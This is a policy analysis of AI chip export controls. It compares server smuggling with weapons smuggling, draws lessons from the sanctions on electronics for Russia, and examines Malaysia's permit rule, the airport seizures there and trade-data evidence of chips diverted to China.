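Finally, a Chinese company can rent chips in another country over a network. No customs officer can stop that, because nothing crosses a border.

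### Ten thousand H100-equivalents as cargo

The simplest way to make up 10,000 H100-equivalents is with 10,000 H100s, which fill 1,250 eight-chip servers. Nvidia's own eight-chip server weighs 170 kilograms packaged, according to NVIDIA (2024), so the order weighs about 213 tonnes. A 777 Freighter lifts 107 tonnes, including pallets, so the order fills two flights or slightly more.

The plane has 27 pallet positions on its main deck and 10 below, according to Boeing (2006). Two flights would carry 74 pallets of about 17 servers each. Seventeen unboxed servers take up less than three cubic metres, so the plane should reach its weight limit before it runs out of room.

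The price of an H100 depends on when and where one buys it. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) gives the original price as $44,000. One smuggler reportedly handled an order of 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 each. At that price, 10,000 would be worth $500 million. The smuggled order would have weighed about 51 tonnes, half of one plane's load.

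The So San's cargo of 15 Scud missiles is the natural comparison. *Hwasong-6 (Scud-C)*, an entry in the missile database of the American think tank CSIS, gives the launch weight of North Korea's version of the Scud-C as 6,095 kilograms, so 15 would weigh about 91 tonnes. Launch weight includes fuel, so the cargo weighed less than that when shipped. The Washington Institute, which studies the Middle East, noted that a $130 million American aid package for Yemen would have paid for the cargo three times over, which puts its price at about $43 million.

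Newer chips provide the same computing power in fewer units. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power, estimates that Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips in 2026 with a combined capacity of 23 million H100-equivalents, or about 3.9 per chip. At that average, 10,000 H100-equivalents would take only about 2,560 chips.

| | 10,000 H100s | The same capacity in average 2026 Nvidia chips | The So San's cargo |
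|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,250 servers | About 320 servers | 15 missiles, 15 warheads and a fuel chemical |
| Weight | 213 tonnes | About 55 tonnes, if a server weighs the same | Missiles at most 91 tonnes |
| Pallets | 74 | About 19 | None |
| Transport | Two 777 Freighters | Half of one | One ship |
| Value | About $500 million | About $100 million, at $40,000 a chip | About $43 million |

A single 777 could have lifted all 15 missiles, so weight was evidently not why they went by ship. Missile smugglers need a carrier that will not ask questions, whereas server smugglers can book space on a scheduled cargo flight and split the order. At the smuggler's price, $43 million would buy about 870 H100s, which fill 109 servers weighing less than 19 tonnes in total. Each new generation of chips also fits the same computing power into a smaller cargo, so a customs service that catches the same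 number of crates every year lets through more computing power.

### Traits that help enforcers

Abdul Qadeer Khan's network could order centrifuge parts in Malaysia because many engineering firms have suitable machine tools, but nobody can make an advanced AI chip in a workshop. TSMC has about 90 percent of the market for the most advanced logic chips, according to the notes to a draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues for halting the race to superhuman AI. Most AI chips come from a TSMC process that probably only two or three plants can run. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory beside the processor. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

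Concentration is weaker among chip designers. Grunewald and Fist put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 80 to 95 percent, and every smuggling case they found involved its products. Google's chips are a growing alternative. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies them, doubled its shipments in one quarter to 2 million H100-equivalents. TSMC makes Google's chips too, so Taiwan's cooperation matters at least as much as Nvidia's. However, once servers have passed through a distributor to small resellers, concentrated manufacturing no longer helps enforcement.

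Chip manufacturing may not stay this concentrated. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that the period in which a few manufacturers could be made to build controls into every chip is ending. Developing the more ambitious controls could take up to four years, and getting them into enough data centres another four.

Serial numbers can be used to trace a server after it leaves the distributor. Grunewald and Fist list them, along with the names of the exporter and the people involved, among the details that would lead directly to enforcement. They propose that sellers notify BIS whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or sold to a new owner. An officer holding a suspect server could then ask BIS who was supposed to have it. Without those records, the serial number identifies only the product. Smugglers can swap the labels, as the defendants in Operation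 Gatekeeper allegedly did. The chip also stores an identifier electronically, but an officer would have to power up the server to read it.

Buyers of smuggled servers also lose the maker's support. Nvidia's H100 server comes with three years of hardware and software support, which a buyer who has hidden its identity cannot safely claim. This probably makes smuggled chips more expensive to run, but not useless. Makers also have limited control over software. According to *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024), a start-up called Tiny Corp. published modified drivers in 2024 that removed a limit Nvidia had placed on its consumer chips.

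The most important difference may be how many chips a buyer needs. A single nuclear warhead that slips through is a disaster, so a weapons coalition that stops nine shipments in ten may still have failed. Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of chips, so stopping even some of them reduces what the buyer can do. If a smuggler divides 1,250 servers into 25 consignments and officers catch one in ten, the smuggler can expect to lose two or three consignments and has about a 7 percent chance of losing none. Each seizure also gives investigators documents and names that may lead to the rest.

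Interdiction is less effective against projects that need few chips. Gupta and colleagues found that a research team associated with the Chinese technology company Tencent used eight H100s, the number in one server, in experiments on generating video games. Interdiction will not keep a few hundred chips from a determined military laboratory, so those who justify the controls mainly by military use can expect less from it.

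Large clusters are also difficult to hide. Nvidia's H100 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, according to the company's *Planning a Data Center Deployment*, so 1,250 of them can need about 13 megawatts before cooling. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a much larger data centre in Inner Mongolia has a capacity of 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents. Its analysts combined company disclosures with satellite images, which they checked for spinning fans and water vapour above the cooling towers.

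Such images show that a data centre is running, but not whose chips are inside or how they got there. Ansari adds that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, and that nobody has published an error rate for the method. If the site is in China, the chips have already arrived and no foreign officer can remove them. Electricity records are more useful in a host state such as Malaysia. A company there that claims to run 1,250 H100 servers but uses one megawatt has either left them idle or sent them elsewhere.

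Chips also lose their value faster than weapons. North Korea's Scud-C has been in service since 1992, while an AI chip lasts a few years, according to the draft treaty's notes. A coalition that fails for a year can recover, because the chips it missed will soon be out of date. Chips lose value more slowly in China, because even Huawei's best chip delivers only about half the computing power of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

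The last advantage for enforcers is that a chip is a computer. As Grunewald and Fist point out, its maker can add software that lets the owner prove where the chip is, which is not possible with enriched uranium.

### Would China manage without the chips?

All this effort would be wasted if Chinese companies could do as well without the controlled chips. Gupta and colleagues argued in 2024 that better software could defeat any control based on hardware thresholds. They based this on Hunyuan-Large, a model Tencent had just released, which matched or beat comparable open models on several tests. Tencent had trained it on Nvidia's H20s, which were then still legal to sell to China. Its engineers saved computing power by building the model from many specialised parts, only a few of which work on any one input, and by using shorter numbers in the calculations. They also spread the model across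 the memory of many chips, and the H20 has more memory than the usual H100, at 96 gigabytes against 80.

Tencent had lawful access to a good Nvidia chip because Washington's threshold limited processing power but not memory. That was a reason to change the threshold, but Hunyuan-Large does not show how Tencent would have fared without any Nvidia chips.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) updates the objection, arguing that smugglers will keep finding routes, that much of developers' progress now comes from better algorithms, and that countries benefit from spreading AI through their economies as well as from having the best model. It cites DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released strong models at far lower cost than its American competitors. It wants governments to add other controls, such as checks on who uses powerful models through the cloud,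 and does not call for abandoning the existing ones.

Its point about spreading AI is sound, because a hospital or factory can get a lot from a small model. The argument from algorithms is weaker, because companies with more chips can use the same efficient methods to train larger models. DeepSeek is also a poor example, since it trained the models that made it famous on H800s bought before Washington restricted them. Grunewald and Fist quote its founder as saying that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem."

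Chinese chipmakers are the more serious challenge. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips now run popular models and have begun to train some. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. But DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI.

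China falls furthest behind in volume. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output, or at most 6 percent at the top of Epoch's range. China is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and only about 240,000 of the chips use Chinese-made HBM. Most of the rest use a slower kind of memory or foreign HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year.

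With only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1 percent of the nearly 100 million that Epoch expects from Nvidia that year. Under optimistic assumptions about new memory factories, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million in 2030, still far fewer than Nvidia's expected output in 2028.

These figures probably understate China's position somewhat. They leave out Huawei's smaller Chinese competitors, and they count arithmetic speed, on which Huawei does worst. Memory bandwidth matters more for some parts of running models, and by that measure Huawei's share in 2028 rises to about 3 percent. But even a threefold error would leave a very large gap.

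The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* goes further, claiming that even a hundredfold rise in production by 2027 would not bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. If Epoch's total of 880,000 for Huawei is right, that claim is wrong, since a hundredfold rise would bring Huawei to 88 million, nearly four times what Nvidia will make this year. The claim is plausible only for the chips Huawei could build with Chinese-made HBM. The Council's more useful estimate is that importing three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own industry could produce before 2028 or 2029.

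The size of the gap makes chips worth controlling, but it also means a modest amount of smuggling could matter a great deal. At 3.9 H100-equivalents a chip, and assuming new servers weigh about as much as old ones, 45 full 777 Freighters could carry as much computing power as Huawei will make in 2026. One undetected flight a week would add more than that in a year.

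## Electronics for Russia: a coalition of suppliers and the countries outside it

Controls on electronics for Russia are the largest test yet of a partial coalition restricting chips of any kind. When Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, most of the countries that design and make advanced components stopped selling them to Russian buyers. China, Turkey, India, the United Arab Emirates and the Central Asian states did not join. Researchers now have four years of trade figures showing where the goods went instead.

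### Twelve members and a shared list

*Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026), a quarterly study from the Kyiv School of Economics (KSE), counts twelve coalition members: Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Singapore joined although it seldom imposes sanctions without UN Security Council approval. Malaysia and Thailand did not join.

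The export control agencies of the United States, the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom led the effort to restrict electronics for Russia. BIS's *Russia Export Controls Communique* (2024) calls the result a "substantially aligned international coalition". Each member kept its own laws but adopted much the same list of banned goods. The US foreign direct product rule covers many foreign-made goods bound for Russia, but Washington gave governments a reason to align by exempting goods from countries that have adopted similar controls.

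Coalition members took time to align their controls. South Korea and Taiwan reported substantial exports to Russia until early 2023, according to the *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2nd ed., 2026). *The Effectiveness of EU Export Bans on Military Goods* (Scheckenhofer, Teti and colleagues, 2026) found that gaps in the EU's own bans weakened them in 2022 and 2023.

The coalition's most useful joint product is a list of 50 types of goods that Russia seeks for its weapons, each identified by a six-digit customs code. BIS's *Common High Priority Items List (CHPL)* (2024) divides them into four tiers:

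- Tier 1 covers integrated circuits, which Russia cannot make for itself in the quality its guided weapons need.
- Tier 2 covers other electronics, mainly for radio communication and navigation.
- Tier 3 covers more widely available parts, such as transistors, cameras and ball bearings.
- Tier 4 covers the equipment for making and testing electronics, and computer-controlled machine tools.

Because the codes are nearly universal, an exporter in Munich, a bank in Dubai and a customs officer in Almaty can all check an invoice against the same list. The European Commission's *List of Common High Priority Items* (2023) is meant partly for customs agencies in partner countries. Importers also use two of the codes, 8471.50 and 8471.80, for AI servers.

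### Pressure on those who did not join

The coalition's tools for dealing with non-members differ mainly in whom they threaten: a buyer, a trading firm, a bank or a whole country.

The mildest measure is a contract term. Since March 2024, EU law has required exporters of the most sensitive goods, including the high-priority items, to put a "no re-export to Russia" clause in their contracts with buyers outside a group of partner countries. The contract must provide a remedy if the buyer breaks the clause, and the exporter must report any breach to its national authority. This costs governments almost nothing, but it relies on a seller that may never learn where its goods went. The clause also binds only the buyer that signs it, not anyone who buys the goods later.

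Governments can also list foreign firms by name and forbid their own companies to deal with them. The EU's April 2026 sanctions package added 120 names, 58 of them connected with Russia's military industry, according to KSE Institute's *Sanctions and the Russian Economy* (2026). It covered suppliers in Kazakhstan, China and the United Arab Emirates, according to Covington's *EU Adopts Additional Sanctions Against Russia and Belarus* (2026). One EU listing shows the kind of ties between firms that investigators have to trace. A German firm sold high-purity hydrogen chloride, a chemical for making chips, to a company in Kazakhstan whose founder also represented the German firm. The Kazakh company supplied it to a Russian company whose majority shareholder was the son of a partner in the German firm.

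Listing companies is slow, and traders can register new ones in days. According to Mondaq's *Current State of US Export Controls* (2025), BIS extended its Entity List restrictions in September 2025 to companies at least half owned by listed ones, suspended the rule six weeks later, and is due to reinstate it in November 2026.

There are fewer banks than traders, and banks have more to lose. In December 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14114, which authorised sanctions on any foreign bank that handles transactions for Russia's military industry. These secondary sanctions punish a third party for dealing with the main target. A bank that loses access to dollars can fail, so even a small risk may persuade it to turn away a profitable customer. The EU has since adopted a similar approach. Its October 2025 sanctions package targeted eight financial institutions in Tajikistan, Kyrgyzstan,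 the United Arab Emirates and Hong Kong, according to The Cipher Brief's *Russia's War Economy Lifeline*.

The EU can also restrict its own sales to an entire country. It created this power, the anti-circumvention tool, in June 2023 and first used it in April 2026, against Kyrgyzstan. The European Commission justified this by saying the Kyrgyz government had done too little to stop European machine tools and telecommunications equipment from going on to Russia. The evidence was unusually clear, since the landlocked country was importing maritime navigation equipment. Even so, the EU took nearly three years to act. EU sanctions need the consent of every member state, and Hungary and Slovakia held up the sanctions package for two months over a dispute about Russian oil.

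The accompanying diplomacy had mixed results. Turkish customs abruptly stopped letting sanctioned goods through to Russia in March 2023, according to The Moscow Times' *Sanctions Loophole Closed as Turkey Blocks Parallel Imports to Russia* (2023). JAMnews' *Chip up the sleeve* links the halt to a visit by the American secretary of state and adds that shipments resumed in April.

### Where the trade went

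Direct sales from the coalition collapsed. The bans cut EU sales of all restricted goods to Russia by 73 percent, and sales of high-priority goods by 93 percent, according to *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia* (Ito, 2026). To separate the effect of the bans from general changes in trade, the paper compared EU exports of about 5,200 types of goods to some 230 trading partners between 2019 and 2024.

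It is harder to tell how much Russia still gets from all suppliers combined. Hilgenstock, Ribakova and colleagues reported in April 2024, in *Using the financial system to enforce export controls*, that Russia's imports of controlled battlefield goods had returned nearly to their pre-invasion level. Two years later, Risinger and colleagues put the value of high-priority imports at less than half of what it had been. Hilgenstock worked on both studies, so the disagreement probably comes from the data rather than the analysts.

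Russia stopped publishing detailed customs figures in 2022, and the unofficial records that researchers used instead became incomplete after 2023. The newer estimate therefore relies on what Russia's trading partners report. Most do, but the United Arab Emirates does not, and Kazakhstan's figures stop in February 2024. Risinger and colleagues compared partners' reports with Russian records where both exist and concluded that partners underreport, with China and Hong Kong probably responsible. The fall in Russia's imports is probably real but smaller than the newer estimate.

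The change in suppliers is much clearer. China provided 25 to 30 percent of Russia's high-priority imports before the war and now provides at least 75 percent. Much of the increase comes from goods made in China replacing goods made in Europe. By 2023, for example, Chinese power converters had replaced nearly all of those from the coalition.

Ito tested how much European equipment was reaching Russia through other countries by comparing five countries' imports of each product from the EU with their exports of the same product to Russia. A 1 percent rise in imports from the EU went with a rise of only 0.02 to 0.03 percent in exports to Russia, and Ito concludes that new suppliers matter far more than re-exports. The link was stronger for high-priority goods passing through Turkey and India, at about 0.08 and 0.09 percent. The test left out Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates, two of the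 best-known re-export centres, so it probably understates re-exports.

Scheckenhofer and colleagues measured that traffic for European military goods and estimated that the bans raised the cost of trading with Russia by 19 percent, far less than a fully enforced ban would have. De La Feld (2026) reports from the same research that Turkey carried 36 percent of the goods that still got through, mainland China 23 percent, Hong Kong 16 percent and the United Arab Emirates 10 percent.

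Until January 2024 these indirect exports ran at 13 to 24 percent of the pre-war average. Since then the coalition has closed the gaps in its bans and put more pressure on the intermediary countries, and the figure has fallen to 6 percent. The research summary gives 8 percent, perhaps because it also counts direct sales. This is the best evidence that pressure on non-members reduced supply, but the coalition closed the gaps at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the fall the pressure caused.

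India provides a clearer test. In 2023 Russia bought between $1 million and $10 million of Tier 3 electronics from India in an average month. By August 2024 it was buying $137 million a month, more than from any country except China. The US Treasury had reportedly sent the association of Indian banks a thinly veiled warning about such transactions in July, and by September the trade had fallen to $7 million. Risinger and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the threat of secondary sanctions. Russian purchases of bearings and similar parts from Malaysia also peaked in August 2024, at $20 million, and stayed below $1 million a month for most of 2025. The timing suggests the same cause, but it could be a coincidence.

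Hong Kong, also a major destination for AI servers, has resisted and enforces only UN sanctions, which Russia can veto. StateWatch's *Hong Kong and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) identified 55 companies there that sent Russia at least $55 million of sanctioned critical goods between the start of 2024 and February 2025. That averages about $1 million each, so sanctioning any one of them would stop very little of the trade.

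### What Russia pays

Middlemen who run risks should charge for them, and several groups have looked for that mark-up. A Bank of Finland study, described in The Moscow Times (2025) and Fortune (2025), tracked export prices from 2021 to 2024. Risinger and Hilgenstock compared what Russia pays with what other buyers pay, and CEPII (2025), a French research centre, estimated how switching suppliers affected Russian import prices. The results differ widely because each study measured something different.

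| Comparison | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Price of controlled Chinese goods, 2021 to 2024 | Up 87% for Russia, 9% for other buyers | Bank of Finland |
| Turkish prices for sanctioned goods sold to Russia, against other Turkish exports | 25–55% increase | Bank of Finland |
| What Russia pays China for high-priority goods, against what China's other customers pay, 2025 | About 300% more | Risinger and Hilgenstock |
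| What Russia pays all its suppliers for high-priority goods, against the world price | Under 50% more for most of the war | Risinger and Hilgenstock |
| Price of Russian imports after the switch to new suppliers | Up 12% | CEPII |

A 300 percent premium means that Russia pays four times as much as China's other customers. Not all of this premium should be attributed to smuggling, because Russia already paid China a premium in 2021, perhaps for better goods or smaller orders. Risinger and Hilgenstock also warn that such figures depend heavily on the treatment of extreme prices. Russia's premium across all its suppliers is much lower, partly because it buys Tier 2 goods from other countries at a discount, and this overall premium seems to have fallen in recent months.

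The Bank of Finland study's data on ball bearings show how export values alone can mislead about supply. The value of Chinese bearing exports to Russia rose by 76 percent, but the number of bearings fell by 13 percent.

Although the December 2023 order threatened banks, Risinger and Hilgenstock found no immediate rise in the Chinese premium. Either Chinese sellers did not feel much more at risk, or the extra cost appeared elsewhere, such as in payment fees.

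### Parts from the battlefield

Ukrainian investigators take apart the missiles and drones that land in their country and record the foreign parts. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) cites an earlier Ukrainian count of 2,797 components, 72 percent of them American. *Sanctions Circumvention* (Shkurenko, 2026) puts the tally at about 5,800 by June 2026, with about 68 percent from American companies. Analog Devices and Texas Instruments, which make inexpensive chips for thousands of ordinary products, led the list.

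These counts prove that Western parts still end up in Russian weapons, but they are a poor measure of the flow. The total grows as investigators examine more wreckage, and a part may come from the stocks that Russia built up before the war. Russia's monthly purchases of Tier 1 circuits from the Netherlands, for example, rose from about $20 million in 2021 to $63 million that December. An American brand also does not show that a part left the United States after 2022, since distributors hold such chips all over the world.

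Re:Russia (2024) reports, based on customs records, that companies from coalition countries made 48.5 percent of the military goods Russia imported between January and October 2023, and that most of those imports arrived through China and Hong Kong.

### Did the pressure cut supply, move it or only make it dearer?

The optimistic reading is that the coalition cut Russia's supply of electronics and made what still arrived expensive. European goods reaching Russia by indirect routes fell by at least half after early 2024, and India's surge ended within weeks. Russia's recorded imports have not recovered, even though it has needed more components every year to expand its arms production. On this reading, each closed route forces Russia to use a worse one. The Bank of Finland's economists accordingly judge the sanctions successful in limiting Russia's access to critical goods.

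The pessimistic reading is that the coalition mostly changed which countries supply Russia. China now sells Russia what Germany and the Netherlands used to sell it. Russia has even increased its imports of computer-controlled machine tools, which it needs to make weapons, although it pays Chinese sellers far more than their other customers do. De La Feld reports that Russia launched more than 4,600 Geran-2 drones, which contain many Western parts, in the first seven weeks of 2026.

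Higher prices are weak evidence in this argument, because the parts cost little compared with the war. According to a US Senate report quoted by Gerut, Russia imported $8.8 billion of materials for military production in the first ten months of 2023, or about $10.6 billion a year. Russian federal spending was roughly $57 billion a month in early 2026, according to KSE Institute figures. If Russia paid double for all those imports, the extra annual cost would be less than a week of federal spending.

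The pessimists are more accurate about the controls' effect on the war, and the optimists about their effect on the flow of goods. Pressure worked on countries such as India, where banks had much more to lose from American sanctions than traders had to gain from trade with Russia. The coalition has never applied comparable pressure to China, the source of three quarters of the supply. The Moscow Times (2026) reports that European governments have held back from major sanctions on Beijing because they fear economic retaliation.

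### Which lessons carry over to AI chips

Russia has got around the controls mainly by buying Chinese products instead, but this works much less well for AI chips because Chinese makers produce so few. Tier 1 circuits are the closest match among Russia's imports, and Chinese substitutes for them are also weak. Hong Kong became Russia's largest source of these circuits, probably by re-exporting Western ones, but its monthly shipments barely match what Russia used to buy from Dutch suppliers alone. Controls therefore seem to cut the quantity a buyer gets when it needs the coalition's own product, even with a large re-export centre outside the coalition.

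Russia can keep building drones with a small supply of parts, but a Chinese company that could obtain only 6 percent of the AI chips it wanted would struggle to train a leading model. Price also matters more for AI chips, since a 300 percent premium on 10,000 H100s would add about $1.3 billion to the cost of a cluster. However, one smuggler's reported price of $50,000 a chip was only about 14 percent above the original price, so smugglers may not yet face risks nearly high enough to justify a 300 percent premium.

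The coalition's statistical methods will work poorly for AI chips. Trade data sorted by customs code are useful for spotting diversion when a small country suddenly imports a product it has no use for, but much less useful when the importer is a large, legitimate customer. Risinger and colleagues found that the coalition sells China so many high-priority goods that nobody could detect re-exports to Russia in the totals. Malaysia, with its many data centres, poses the same problem for AI chips.

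Pressure through banks looks more promising, because a bank can see who pays for a shipment, while a customs officer sees only the declared customer. In the ALX Solutions case, for example, the money came from China. In November, BIS warned countries that tolerate evasion about trade measures but did not mention banks, so Washington has not yet used bank pressure, its most effective tool against Russia's suppliers, to enforce the chip controls.

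The politics may be harder for AI chips, however. The countries that matter most, such as Malaysia and Thailand, are smaller than China and should be easier to influence, as India was. But India gave up only about $130 million a month in sales to Russia, whereas these countries would be risking their data-centre industries, and China can retaliate against them in ways that Russia could not. Suppliers also have more at stake. Export bans to Russia cost French exporters little overall, although a few firms suffered badly (Lefebvre, 2026, *The Cost of EU Export Bans to Russia and Their Circumvention*). Nvidia, by contrast, had billions of dollars of sales in China to lose.

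## Malaysia: a permit rule and seizures at Kuala Lumpur airport

Malaysia does not belong to any group of chip suppliers, but its customs officers have made the largest publicly reported airport seizures of AI servers in Southeast Asia. AI chips pass through the country and are also used in its data centres, which give it a strong reason to stay on good terms with Washington. Data-centre and cloud projects accounted for RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion) of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*.

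### American pressure and the rule of July 2025

In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said the United States had asked his government to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country. He said Washington wanted to ensure that servers reached their intended destinations and did not "suddenly move to another ship" (Fortune, 2025). Zafrul set up a task force with the digital minister to tighten the rules. In early July, news reports said Washington was considering limits on AI chip exports to Malaysia and Thailand. Malaysia's new permit rule followed about a week later, on 14 July (Chee, 2025, *Malaysia Puts US AI Chips On Tighter Export Control*).

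In *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) told companies to respect international obligations to avoid secondary sanctions, the threat that had frightened Indian banks away from trade with Russia. According to The Sun's *MITI belum temui bukti penyeludupan cip AI prestasi tinggi*, Zafrul gave reporters the same reason and said that MITI, working with the police, customs and the communications regulator, had found no evidence of chip smuggling. American pressure therefore probably did more than any discovery of smuggling to set the rule's timing.

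### A weapons law applied to chips

The rule is based on the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which aims to keep Malaysia's trade from helping anyone build weapons of mass destruction. The Act mainly controls goods on its Strategic Items List, which need a permit to be exported or moved through the country. Section 12, a catch-all control, covers unlisted goods that traders know, or have reasonable grounds to suspect, will serve a "restricted activity". Traders must notify the Strategic Trade Secretariat, a MITI office, at least 30 days before moving such goods, and the secretariat decides whether they may proceed with a permit.

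MITI announced that all exports, transshipments and transits of high-performance AI chips of US origin now needed a permit. The directive it issued the same day covers chips from any country and uses technical thresholds largely copied from the American rules, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. But it applies only where there is a suspected restricted activity, which the Act defines as work on weapons of mass destruction and their delivery systems, or dealings with people who do such work. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) concludes that, on a plain reading, a trader with no reason to suspect a weapons use need not notify anyone. Someone who flew servers from Kuala Lumpur to a Chinese company that builds chatbots could then break American law without breaking this Malaysian rule.

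MITI narrowed the gap in December 2025 with an industry guideline, described in *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers* (Popular AI, 2026). Traders whose equipment meets the technical thresholds, or who are unsure whether it does, now submit a form naming the chip, its maker, the end user and the intended use, and the secretariat tells them whether they need a permit. The guideline also states that the rules apply inside free trade zones. But a guideline probably cannot widen an offence defined in the Act, so a defendant could still argue that nothing pointed to weapons.

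According to the Malaysian law firm Donovan & Ho, a permit applicant must submit a re-export licence from the country the goods came from and the manufacturer's product classification. BIS issues that licence for American-controlled chips, which ties Malaysia's decisions to Washington's and lets Malaysian officials refuse a shipment without judging the Chinese buyer themselves.

Anyone who knowingly breaks section 12 faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to RM10 million (about $2.4 million), and a company faces a fine of up to RM20 million. The maximums are lower for those who break it unknowingly.

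MITI said it used the catch-all to close a gap while it reviewed whether to add AI chips to the Strategic Items List. It did not explain why it could not add them at once, but two reasons are likely. A directive under section 12 could take effect the same day, whereas the list reflects weapons commitments that Malaysia shares with many other countries, which do not include the American chip thresholds. Listing the chips would also have required a permit for every shipment, including the lawful ones on which Malaysia's electronics trade depends. The drawback of using the catch-all is that it applies a weapons test to goods that mostly go to commercial buyers.

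### Two shipments in the free trade zone

On 5 June 2026, customs officers inspected a warehouse in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur International Airport and found 72 servers containing advanced AI chips, listed in the papers as "computer components". Customs said the servers were on their way to another Asian country and opened an investigation under section 12, according to Malay Mail's *Customs bust RM52.9m AI server syndicate at KLIA Free Trade Zone* (2026). Five days later, officers stopped a different shipment, declared as computer spare parts, and found computer casings holding vape cartridges suspected of containing methamphetamine. Officers searching such shipments for drugs may therefore also find AI servers.

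Officers found 30 more servers in the same zone on 15 October. They had arrived from one Asian country on a single air waybill (the transport document for an air shipment) and were due to leave for another. The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026) explains that smugglers use free trade zones to hide a shipment's origin before it moves on.

| | June seizure | October seizure |
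|---|---|---|
| Servers | 72 | 30 |
| Customs valuation | RM52.9 million (about $13 million) | RM49.5 million (about $12 million) |
| Average per server | About $180,000 | About $400,000 |
| Declared as | "Computer components" | "Electronic components" |
| Alleged offence | Breach of section 12 | Re-export without the required permit |
| Called in for questioning | A freight forwarder | A Malaysian firm that arranged the shipment |
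| Announced | 26 June | 28 October |

The difference in value per server suggests that the two seizures involved different equipment. Eight H100s at the smuggler's reported price of $50,000 each would cost $400,000, which matches the October average. The June servers may have held older or fewer chips. If every server held eight chips, the two seizures together removed 816 chips, far fewer than a company needs to train a leading model.

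The Straits Times' *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* reports that the airport's customs director, Aspalila Ag Tuah, said in October that one syndicate was behind both shipments. She said customs had linked it to at least five cases, with seizures worth more than RM100 million in total. The June and October shipments alone were worth RM102.4 million, so unless the total is well above RM100 million, the other cases involved cargo worth very little. Customs has published almost nothing about them.

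Malaysia has also withheld most of the facts outsiders need to judge the two large cases. In June, Zulkifli Muhammad, Aspalila's predecessor, would not disclose the servers' origin, the chips' country of manufacture or the destination, according to CNA's *Malaysian customs foil US$13 million AI chip smuggling bid*. Aspalila was no more forthcoming in October. Neither named the buyer or the chip model, so outsiders cannot check whether the servers meet the directive's thresholds. China is the most likely destination, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*, but no Malaysian official has said so. Investigators often withhold such details, and Malaysia may also prefer not to accuse its largest trading partner in public.

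Police had made no arrests over the June seizure by 28 October, according to AviationPros' *Malaysian Airport Customs Seize $12.1 Million in Suspected Smuggled AI Chips*, and there seems to be no public report of a charge since. The weapons test may be part of the reason, because a prosecutor would have to connect a freight forwarder's false label to a suspected weapons use. Singapore's prosecutors have instead charged people over the false papers themselves.

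Still, officers in Kuala Lumpur could keep the cargo, whereas the Spanish navy could not keep the So San's missiles. Even if nobody goes to prison, the owners have lost 102 servers.

### Three billion dollars missing from Malaysia's records

Seizures are a poor measure of how much gets through. Trade statistics allow a rough estimate, because a lawful shipment should appear in the customs figures of both the exporting and the importing country. Economists compare the two records, known as mirror statistics, and look for gaps that ordinary errors cannot explain.

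Juniewicz's September 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, applied this idea to servers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a gap of $3.2 billion.

Smugglers could easily produce such a gap, because they have reason to lie at only one of the two borders. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) points out that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal inside China, so a Chinese importer can usually declare a server accurately, while the exporter in Malaysia needs to hide it. If an officer had cleared the June shipment as "computer components", it would have been missing from Malaysia's recorded server exports.

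Lawful trade can produce gaps too. Import figures usually include freight and insurance, which export figures leave out, and goods that leave in December may arrive in January. Neither comes close to explaining a sixfold difference. Mismatched customs codes matter more, since one country can classify a machine as a processing unit and the other as computer parts.

The most serious innocent explanation for the gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade figures is that importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they are going next. If a factory in Malaysia builds a server and a distributor in Singapore sells it to a Chinese buyer, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Singapore. That sale may be legal, since many servers contain no AI chips and Nvidia could sell its H20 to China without a licence until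 April 2025. The same convention can also hide smuggling, because China may record a Taiwanese server that passes through Kuala Lumpur as an import from Taiwan, which leaves it out of the gap.

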